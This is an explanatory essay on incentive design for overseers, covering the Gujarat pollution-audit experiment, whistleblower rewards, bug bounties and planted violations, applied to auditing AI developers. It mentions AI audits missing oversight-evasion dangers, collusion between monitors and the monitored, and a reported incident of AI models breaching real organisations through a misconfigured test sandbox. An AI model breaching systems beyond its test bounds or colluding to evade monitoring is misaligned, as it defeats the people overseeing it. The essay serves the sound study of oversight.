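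This regulator earns nothing extra by approving false information. But its loss from not regulating is the same whether or not firms are honest, so the model partly assumes the vigilance that a government would need to create. Paying a real overseer only when users adopt safe products would also require someone else to establish which products were safe.

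## The Gujarat experiment: fixed pay, random assignment and checks on auditors

A government can pay an overseer for telling the truth only if someone can check what the overseer reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which a second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements of factory pollution. These repeat measurements, called back-checks, were one of four changes to the way auditors got their work and their pay. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

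### Audits that cost less than their measurements

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The auditor sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

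The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that reported a payment under the old system paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

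Everybody involved knew that the reports were unreliable. The board hardly reviewed them, and manufacturers sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did nothing with them, but lost in 2010. According to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the court told the board to ensure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office".

### Four changes at once

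The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system as a control group. The treatment changed four things:

- The economists picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool, which the economists had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. That covered the average cost and left a small profit.
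- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of the visits, which typically came about ten days after their own. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not checking their competitors.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on its accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the design depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. If nobody checked the work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or return part of it to the plant. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to invent the numbers. The fixed fee also protects plants, because otherwise an auditor they can't dismiss could charge a great deal for a favorable report.

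### The formula for accuracy pay

For each pollutant, the economists calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts all pollutants on the same scale. The economists then averaged the gaps for six water measurements and for three air pollutants, and gave the two averages equal weight:

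score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2

(The article prints sums instead of averages, but its text and its explanation of the score both require averages.)

For example, one measure of water pollution had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203. If an auditor reported 28 and the back-check found 231, the gap would be −1. If all the other readings matched, the water average would be −1/6 and the score −1/12. The same gap in an air pollutant would count twice as much, because there are half as many air pollutants as water pollutants.

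The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay therefore stayed at 45,000. Since pay depended on rank, half the auditors would get the top rate even if they all became careless.

The gaps can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. This is useful because pollution varies from day to day, and an honest auditor will sometimes read higher than the back-check and sometimes lower. These differences average out over many readings, but consistent underreporting does not. However, an auditor could understate one pollutant, overstate another and still get a perfect score.

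### What the auditor is paid for

This design doesn't reward auditors for catching a plant or for clearing it, because scores too far above or below zero are equally inaccurate.

An accurate auditor still earns the full amount if every plant is clean, so it loses no income when plants clean up because they expect honest audits. If an auditor reports a dirty plant as clean, its score and pay are likely to fall. Like vigilant incentives, accuracy pay doesn't reduce the overseer's income when deterrence works, but under accuracy pay the government can choose how many misses to look for instead of waiting for them to surface.

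The bonus looks too small to explain the results by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the samples properly costs an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while dropping from the top pay rate to the bottom one costs only 17,500. Over a single year, an auditor would still have made more money by making up the numbers. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates, or their place in a scheme that paid nearly twice the usual price. The cost estimate may also be too high, since more auditors volunteered in both years than the scheme could use.

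### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some control plants. Auditors there had no warning that this could happen, and the results didn't affect their pay. The table compares the shares of all pollutant readings that were within the legal limits. It also shows the shares of readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, that were just below the limit (75–100% of it).

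| | Auditors reported | Back-checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limits, old system | 85% | 56% |
| Within the limits, new system | 67% | 62% |
| Particulates just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particulates just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings were falsely reported as within the limits. The new system cut that to about 5%, a reduction of 81%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the last row indicates.

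For particulates, auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors had hidden dirty plants and failed to give some very clean ones credit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

### The same auditors under both systems

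The new system might have looked good only because it attracted more honest audit firms. To test this, the economists compared reports from firms that worked under both systems in the same year, as 9 of the 42 did in 2009 and 15 of the 34 did in 2010. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limits under the new system than under the old one. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

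The same auditors reported differently depending on who had hired them. Extra income can't explain this, because a firm could have spent money earned at plants in the treatment group on better work at the others. Nor can the auditors' awareness of being in a study, since they would have had it at every plant. For AI, this suggests that a government should focus more on what it pays auditors for than on finding honest ones.

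This comparison gave weaker evidence when the economists subtracted the back-check reading from each report to allow for changes in actual pollution. The improvement within firms was then about half of the original understatement, and with so few matched readings, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 12% of the time.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment can't settle this, because every treatment plant got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

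Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which gives a clue about its effect. Auditors' readings at treatment plants fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year they jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group and the earlier trend. That suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the effect of any other change at treatment plants on the same date would look the same in the data. The readings were also higher than in the control group from the beginning, when accuracy had no stated effect on pay, so random assignment, the flat fee and the back-checks must have made some difference without the bonus.

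Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks also improved accuracy. After a recent back-check at one of their control plants, auditors became more accurate at other control plants. A recent back-check made no difference at treatment plants, where auditors already expected checks.

Italy provides a test of random assignment by itself. Until 2011, mayors appointed the auditors who examined their own towns' budgets. The country then switched to choosing auditors at random, starting at different times in different towns. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used those differences in timing to estimate the effect. Towns with randomly assigned auditors had larger budget surpluses, repaid more debt and became better at raising taxes. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been at most risk of capture, as one would expect if independence was the cause. It was also larger with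 more expert auditors. The study measures towns' finances rather than the accuracy of audits, so it isn't quite a replication, but it makes it more believable that random assignment contributed to the results in Gujarat.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the plants. Treatment plants polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than control plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that took part, reports the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The average difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

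The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while the rest polluted as much as before. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so an honest audit posed little risk to a plant slightly above the limit.

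The economists also tested more frequent inspections, with the board's recently retired staff roughly doubling visits to some plants, from two to four a year. In early results from *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to one of its funders, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The team's closing report to the US National Science Foundation, reposted by Grantome, describes a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Better incentives for auditors seem to have been better value. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, although they counted only equipment in the cost of cleaning up.

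Better audits couldn't help at the roughly 30% of plants that filed no report in a typical year. That share did not differ significantly between the groups, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to file.

### After the experiment

On January 23, 2015, the board reformed its audit system on the basis of the study, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the research. The board now assigns auditors at random and has academic auditors recheck their work. Plants still pay for their audits, but the board sets a fixed fee in advance. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors so that neither they nor the board's officials can influence the choice. 3ie does not list accuracy pay among the reforms, and the economists had not included it in their recommendations.

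A later review, *Other important issues*, was less encouraging. This chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on Gujarat's air pollution covers 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some of the auditors' air readings didn't match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six reports gave a plant's total emissions, and five of those totals were miscalculated. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public couldn't see the reports.

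The chapter doesn't specify whether the mismatched readings were too low, and it covers power stations and refineries as well as textile plants, so it doesn't show whether the old kind of false report has returned. It does suggest that the board had too few staff to follow up. Gujarat had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the number of permits it had granted rose from about 21,000 in 2008 to 73,500 in 2020.

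Other governments copied parts of the design. In 2017 the Odisha State Pollution Control Board, in eastern India, decided to pick auditors at random and pay them itself, while plants paid the board a set fee. Plants that submitted such an audit were exempt from routine inspections, so a false report could do more damage than in Gujarat.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued in August 2025, also require random assignment. But another clause allows auditors to take on audits that the company itself assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. The rules do ban auditors from having other financial ties to the company, but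 the experiment suggests that this is not enough. In January 2026 the government expanded these auditors' role, letting them visit plants to verify compliance, as Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reported.

### From factories to AI developers

A back-check works when a second team can measure the same thing again. The colleges in Gujarat tested for the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. Back-checks could work similarly for AI if the developer keeps the audited version of its model available. A second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests and would soon notice if the auditor had skipped tests or invented results.

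An auditor and a back-checker would sometimes disagree even if both reported honestly. The fault described earlier, for example, appeared in 5 of 32 runs of the same task. If each of them ran the task once, there would be about a 26% chance that exactly one of them would see the fault. As with pollution, the government would have to average over many tests before cutting anyone's pay.

The greater difficulty is that accuracy is measured by agreement with the back-check. Gujarat's auditors knew which pollutants to look for and had reliable ways to measure them, so honesty and effort were enough. An AI auditor also has to search for dangers that nobody has listed. If the auditor and the back-checker both rely on public benchmarks that don't test for evading human oversight, they will both miss that danger even when their results agree perfectly. The auditor would also have a reason not to search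 further, because a finding the back-checker couldn't reproduce might count as an error. Paying for accuracy therefore encourages auditors to report the results of known tests honestly, but does little to encourage them to develop new tests.

The number of companies also matters. If five developers each had one audit a year, and each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, about a third of years would have no back-checks. This is easy to fix, because a government could afford to back-check all five audits.

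Random assignment is harder to adapt. A Gujarat plant could be assigned any of dozens of audit firms, whereas an AI developer might face only two or three with the necessary skills, and could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. That probably applies to AI companies, but longer assignments also give auditor and client more time to become friendly. Adding less capable firms to the pool would make assignments less predictable, but some audits would then lack the expertise that mattered in Italy.

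## Whistleblower rewards and bug bounties: paying for disclosure and paying for detection

A government or a company can also offer money to people who are not auditors, such as an engineer who knows about a failed safety test or a freelance researcher who attacks an AI model. The engineer is paid for disclosing a problem and the researcher for detecting one. The price of disclosure depends mainly on what the engineer might lose by reporting, while the price of detection depends on how common unsafe behaviour is.

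### The price of disclosure

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that. Somebody in this position who cared only about money would speak up if

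chance of an award × award > chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million if their employer retaliated against them for whistleblowing, and they think there is a 50% chance of that happening. The expected cost is $1 million, so a guaranteed award of slightly more is enough. If the engineer has only a 10% chance of receiving the award, it has to exceed $10 million. If legal protection cuts the chance of retaliation to 10%, the expected cost falls to $200,000, and an award of just over $2 million is enough even with the same 10% chance of receiving it.

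People also report dangers out of conscience. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, though no one was offering them a reward. Protection may matter more than money to people like them.

### The price of a search

An outsider who has to look for unsafe behaviour will do so only if

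share of developers that are unsafe × gain in detection rate × reward > cost of searching

The gain in detection rate is the detection rate with a proper search minus the rate without one. The table uses a search cost of 1 and a gain of 0.6, as in Bova et al.'s examples.

| Unsafe developers | Reward must exceed | Searches that earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | 60% |
| 50% | 3.3 | 30% |
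| 10% | 17 | 6% |
| 1% | 167 | 0.6% |

The government's average payment per search doesn't rise down the table. A reward of 167 that goes to 0.6% of searchers averages about 1 per search, the same as a reward of 3.3 that goes to 30% of them. Low rates are difficult because the government has to guess the share of unsafe developers before it sets the reward. If it assumes 1% when the true share is 50%, it pays an average of 50 per search, though each search costs the searcher only 1. If it assumes 50% when the true share is 1%, a searcher expects to earn only 0.02 and doesn't search.

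Searchers also have to be able to go a long time without a reward. With a 0.6% chance of success per search, more than half would have earned nothing after 100 searches. Only a large firm could bear that risk, and a large firm might prefer steadier work.

Competition raises the required reward further. If two outsiders search the same developer and only the first to report a problem is rewarded, each one's chance of reporting it first falls from 0.6 to 0.42. If half of developers are unsafe, the reward must then exceed 4.8 instead of 3.3.

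### What happens when deterrence works

The search condition is the inspection game's equilibrium formula rearranged, so successful deterrence reduces the incentive to search just as it reduces the incentive to inspect. With a reward of 17, searchers stop once fewer than 10% of developers are unsafe. The government can raise the reward each time this happens, or plant known faults so that there is always something to find.

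Paying for disclosure avoids most or all of this problem. If only one developer in a hundred is unsafe, an engineer there still knows about the failed test and faces the same risk of retaliation, so an award that was large enough when half of developers were unsafe is still large enough. Engineers at the other 99 receive nothing, but they haven't spent time or money on a search. A government can therefore leave the same offer in place for years and pay only when somebody has something to report.

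A whistleblower reward can't uncover dangers that no insider knows about. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. A reward could have prompted an engineer to report the misconfiguration only if the engineer had noticed it.

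Disclosure rewards may give developers a reason to avoid finding problems, because an employee can report a failed test but has much less to report if nobody ran the test. Managers who fear informants could run fewer tests or tell fewer people the results. A government that pays for disclosure should probably also require developers to run certain tests, so that skipping them is a violation an insider can report.

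Insiders could be more useful for checking the overseers. Staff at a low-quality auditor know that it didn't run the tests it billed for. If their reports raised the share of misses that the government discovers from 25% to 50%, the minimum vigilant payment would fall from 4 to 2.

### Evidence from programmes that pay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays informants under a 2010 law. An informant whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, the agency received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Recipients got an average of $2.4 million each,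 enough to cover a loss like the one Kokotajlo risked.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued whistleblower awards to 48 people and final denials to 275. Some of the people it denied had sent information that the enforcement staff never used, or hadn't come forward until after investigators asked. Even useful informants can be denied. One informant helped the staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money from the offender by the time of its final order.

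Because the SEC pays informants a share of the sanctions, they may gain by waiting while the fraud grows, and those who took part in the fraud could try to profit from it twice. The agency therefore cuts awards to informants who delayed unreasonably (eight times in fiscal 2025) or who were involved in the misconduct or benefited financially from it (four times). It may also pay more to people who used their company's internal reporting system, which reduces the temptation to bypass that system.

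Awards also depend on how actively the agency enforces the rules, because informants receive a share of the fines it imposes. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in fiscal 2023 and 348 in fiscal 2026, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). This kind of disclosure reward therefore doesn't solve the problem of a lazy or captured overseer, because the same overseer decides whether to act on the informant's evidence.

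The other big American programme is the older False Claims Act, passed in 1863 and strengthened since. It lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Most of these informants can start a case without first persuading an agency to act, although it helps a great deal if the government joins.

It is hard to establish whether awards bring in more reports. SEC awards fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to about $60 million in 2025, yet the number of tips in the following year dropped only slightly, from about 27,000 to 26,000. This is weak evidence against an effect, because people decide whether to report based on what they might receive years later, and one famous award may attract more attention than an annual total. Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*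 cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that awards encourage whistleblowing. The blog is an advocacy site, so it would be expected to cite such a finding.

Better evidence comes from comparing industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) looked at alleged frauds in large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are available because the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The paper found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

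The SEC appears to have a worse problem with low-quality tips, but the prospect of a reward probably doesn't explain it. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips the agency received in fiscal 2025, and the same two sent over 14,000 the year before. Someone who expected to be paid for tips would be unlikely to submit thousands a year. These tips burden the agency whatever the motive.

### AI whistleblower law in late 2026

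The new AI laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of a danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expects a model to cause $200 million in damage would be protected only if another of the law's provisions applied.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the developer has broken no law. That matters because many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are still legal. The act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal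 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent. The act was still pending in early November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were also still pushing for additions to the defence bill that month. If the act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

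A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could leave the future of SB 53 in doubt.

The European Union has gone further in protecting whistleblowers. At the end of November 2025, its AI Office opened a reporting channel for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Informants can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. If a company dismisses an informant, it has to prove that the report wasn't the reason (Digital Magazin,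 *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*).

Putting the burden of proof on the company could make a large difference. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case. The rule makes reporting less risky for employees at no cost to the government.

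| Scheme | Who can use it | Protection from retaliation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of AI developers | Yes | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees, former employees and contractors | Yes, if it passes | None |
| EU reporting channel and directive | People with professional ties to a provider | Yes | None |
| SEC programme | People with original information on securities violations | Yes, for employees | 10–30% of sanctions collected |
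| False Claims Act | People who know of fraud against the US government | Yes, for employees | 15–30% of the recovery |

Employees of AI developers in the US can already earn rewards for whistleblowing, but only for exposing deception of investors or government customers. This could cover a company that lies about its safety tests in a share offering, but not one that builds something dangerous without telling investors anything false.

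A law could extend the SEC's formula to AI. The Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, and an informant's share would be $3 million to $9 million. That would be enough for the engineer with one chance in ten of an award if she were protected, but without protection she would need $10 million. This suggests passing the protections first. But a danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, and therefore no award. To encourage reports of those dangers, a government would have to pay for the information directly, perhaps when a report leads a developer to change or withdraw a system.

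Outside researchers, who would have to do the searching, are worst off because they get neither the pay nor full protection. According to Digital Magazin, EU rules let someone with no contract with the company report a problem but don't automatically give them the protections employees have, and anyone who hacks into a system for evidence gets no protection.

### Why bug bounties work

Companies pay some of these outsiders through bug bounty programmes, which offer prizes to security researchers who report valid flaws in a company's systems. OpenAI started one in 2023. Bova et al. cite evidence that researchers keep finding flaws through these programmes, and that the programmes cost about as much as a few extra software engineers. Based on the models in earlier sections, we would expect problems, because the prizes go only to people who find something and so look like an adversarial incentive.

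Bova et al. attribute this to who offers the money and what happens after a flaw is found. The company runs the programme because it wants to know about its flaws, and generally nobody punishes it for what the researchers find. It mainly loses the time it takes to repair the flaw. It therefore has no reason to hide things from good researchers, or to become safe only when they are watching. Better researchers also earn more, whereas high-quality auditors lose money in the auditor model.

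Bova et al. warn that this could change if a regulator penalised or restricted AI companies based directly on bug bounty results. The programme would then resemble an audit under adversarial incentives. An example with invented numbers shows how the company could lose interest in the programme. Suppose a flaw has a 50% chance of leading to an attack that costs the company 10, and repairing it in time costs 1. The table shows the company's expected loss, excluding the bounty, under different rules for a fine of 6.

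| Rule | Loss if nobody reports the flaw | Loss if a researcher reports it | Most the company would pay for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Fine for reported flaws only | 5 | 7 | Nothing |
| Fine for reported flaws and for attacks | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Fine for attacks only | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A fine on reported flaws makes the company better off not knowing about them, so it would close its bounty programme or restrict it to trivial faults. A fine that applies only after an attack instead raises the value of a report from 4 to 7. A regulator that wants to use penalties could therefore exempt flaws that a company learns about through its bounty programme, but only if the company repairs them promptly.

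As researchers work through a bug bounty programme, the next flaw becomes harder to find, and the prizes don't rise fast enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where flaws are still easy to find. This may be less of a problem for a company that releases new AI models every few months, because each release brings new flaws.

Raising the prizes has its own risks. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, warns in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that six-figure prizes could create perverse incentives and drain the supply of developers and testers. If finding flaws pays much better than preventing them, some of the people who prevent them will switch. An employee could also plant a flaw and split the prize with a friend outside. The article also discusses security expert Dan Geer's idea of buying up flaws until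 none are left for attackers. Geer notes that this works only if flaws are scarce, which is when they are hardest to find.

A bounty programme is not a substitute for an audit. Bova et al. expect bounties to catch flaws that malicious users could exploit, but not necessarily problems built into a system's design. A bounty programme also isn't meant to show that a company complies with the rules. The company decides what researchers may examine, so it could run a generous programme for its public chatbot while nobody outside the company tests a more dangerous model that it uses internally.

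### False and exaggerated reports

Anyone who earns money only by finding problems has a reason to invent them. Making up a report pays if

chance of acceptance × reward > cost of making it up + chance of rejection × penalty

Suppose a fake report costs 0.1 to produce and a rejected one carries no penalty. With a reward of 3.3, faking is profitable if at least 3% of fakes are accepted. When unsafe developers are rare, honest searching requires a reward of 167, and faking is then profitable even if only one fake in a thousand is accepted. A penalty of 10 for each rejected report raises the acceptance rates needed for profit to about 76% and 6%. The rewards needed to keep people searching after deterrence has worked therefore attract the most fraud.

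Proof requirements make false reports less likely to be accepted. A software flaw is fairly easy to prove, because the company can repeat the researcher's steps for exploiting it. The SEC is stricter and pays only after the information has contributed to a successful case, so an informant can't profit from a false accusation unless the agency also gets the case wrong. The SEC can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in fiscal 2025.

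These rules protect the award money better than they protect the staff's time, because a tip takes almost no effort to send but staff have to read it. In November 2026, whistleblower lawyers said that AI was leading to a surge of tips, according to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026). However, the SEC's own count was slightly down for the year to September.

Rare violations make this worse, even for disclosure. Suppose each developer has one potential informant. Half of those who know of a real violation report it, and one in a hundred at safe companies reports a violation that didn't happen, by mistake or for money. If half of developers are unsafe, 98% of the reports are true. If 1% are unsafe, only about a third are. The award doesn't need to rise as violations become rarer, but the office has to spend more on checking for each true report, and it may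 miss a real violation once it is used to false alarms.

Requiring strict proof also disadvantages people who honestly report AI faults, because the faults don't always appear on demand. Khurdi found one fault in 5 of 32 runs of an office task, so a single run would usually miss it. A company would confirm a report of that fault 82% of the time with ten runs and about 95% of the time with 18. Whoever judges the reports should therefore commit in advance to a number of runs, and should not fine people whose findings fail to reappear.

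It is harder to verify how severe a flaw is than to verify that it exists. A researcher can show that a chatbot gave instructions for making a weapon, but specialists must judge whether the instructions would work, and the reward may depend on their answer. Researchers probably exaggerate severity more often than they invent flaws, since they can exaggerate by overstating what real evidence shows.

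It makes sense to require less proof for protecting insiders than for paying them. The pending federal proposals would protect anyone who reasonably believes there is a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. An engineer who sees worrying test results can't be expected to prove a future disaster, and shouldn't have to risk a career on being right. An award can wait until someone has confirmed the report.

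## Planted violations as a test of the overseer

An overseer that deters every violation has nothing to find, so its reports look like those of an overseer that never searched. AI companies have the same difficulty with their own audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by researchers at Anthropic, names validation, or knowing whether an audit missed anything, as one of the two major challenges of alignment auditing. A planted violation, a known fault placed in what the overseer inspects, gives a good overseer something to find even when every developer is behaving well.

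### Rahman's contract

The economic case for planting violations comes from *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012). Its 2010 working paper version begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. A bonus for reporting a match fails in the same way. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

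Rahman's solution is for Ann to occasionally take money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will get him paid until he has counted the money.

In the formal version, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday, and watching costs Robinson 1. On a share s of days, the owner secretly tells Friday to shirk. Robinson's pay is

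- 1 / s if he reports shirking on a day when the owner asked for it
- 1 / (1 − s) if he reports work on a day when the owner asked for work

With s at 10%, these payments are 10 and 1.11. If Robinson watches, he is always right and expects to earn 2, or 1 after the cost of watching. If he stays in bed and always reports work, he is right nine times in ten and also expects to earn 1. He expects the same if he always reports shirking. Slightly larger payments therefore make watching the best choice.

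The payment for finding planted shirking must grow as the shirking gets rarer, reaching 100 if s is 1%. If s is zero, no payment works, because Robinson can report every day, without looking, that Friday worked, and always be right. The owner can make Friday's shirking as rare as he likes, but can't eliminate it. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement.

The paper's general theorem addresses the worry that somebody must monitor Robinson, somebody else must monitor that person, and so on. It holds that a pattern of behaviour is virtually enforceable, whatever the parties' preferences, exactly when every departure from it is detectable. A departure is detectable if it would change the probability of some report or other signal, given something the other people might do, even rarely. The monitor's own shortcuts don't have to be detectable. If a shortcut leads to the same reports as proper watching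 whatever Friday does, it catches shirking just as well, and the owner has no reason to forbid it. If it leads to different reports, the owner can expose it by planting violations.

The contract needs demanding conditions. The owner must be able to commit to the payments, which may be very large, and Robinson must not know what the owner told Friday. Friday can't run the scheme himself, because he would avoid paying Robinson by ignoring his own instruction to shirk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer shouldn't run the tests of its own auditor.

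Collusion is the main weakness, as Rahman concedes. If Friday tells Robinson about his instructions, neither of them has to make an effort. The owner can adjust the payments so that Friday gains nothing by telling, but can't stop Robinson from buying the information. Rahman finds that collusion-proof payments are possible with a second worker. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies chains in which each guardian watches the next. He finds that monitoring is impossible if neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals and rewards and punishments are limited.

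### What planting does to the reward

Planting faults could lower the reward needed to make outside researchers search. Under the search condition for these researchers, with a search cost of 1, a detection gain of 0.6 and a true violation rate of 1%, the reward for a find had to exceed about 167. If the government plants faults in a further 20% of cases, 21% of all cases contain something to find, and the minimum reward falls to 1 / (0.21 × 0.6), or about 8.

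| True violation rate | Minimum reward, nothing planted | Faults planted in a further 5% | Faults planted in a further 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 11 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 167 | 28 | 7.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,667 | 33 | 8.3 |
| 0% | No reward is enough | 33 | 8.3 |

The government doesn't save on rewards, which still average about 1 per search, and it has to pay for making the faults. But it no longer needs to know how rare violations are, because the last column hardly changes at violation rates below 1%. Searchers also get a steadier income. At a rate of 1%, the chance of earning nothing from 20 searches falls from about 89% to 7%.

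A government could pay overseers only for reporting planted faults. An overseer that can't tell them from real ones has to report both, and its income doesn't depend on how developers behave. This removes the temptation in the inspection game to deter slightly too little. With Bova et al.'s values, planting in 20% of audits and a reward of 10, a high-quality overseer earns 0.2 after costs whether developers are always safe, always unsafe or conditional, while a low-quality one earns nothing. Neither bounties nor vigilant pay achieves that in the basic model. The drawback is that high-quality overseers also stay where society would prefer faster development, so over-regulation becomes more likely.

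### Paying people to check AI output

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, reach a similar design from a different problem, that of people paid to correct an AI system's answers. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a person who makes an effort e catches a wrong answer with probability q(e), the share of correct final answers is

1 − p(1 − q(e))

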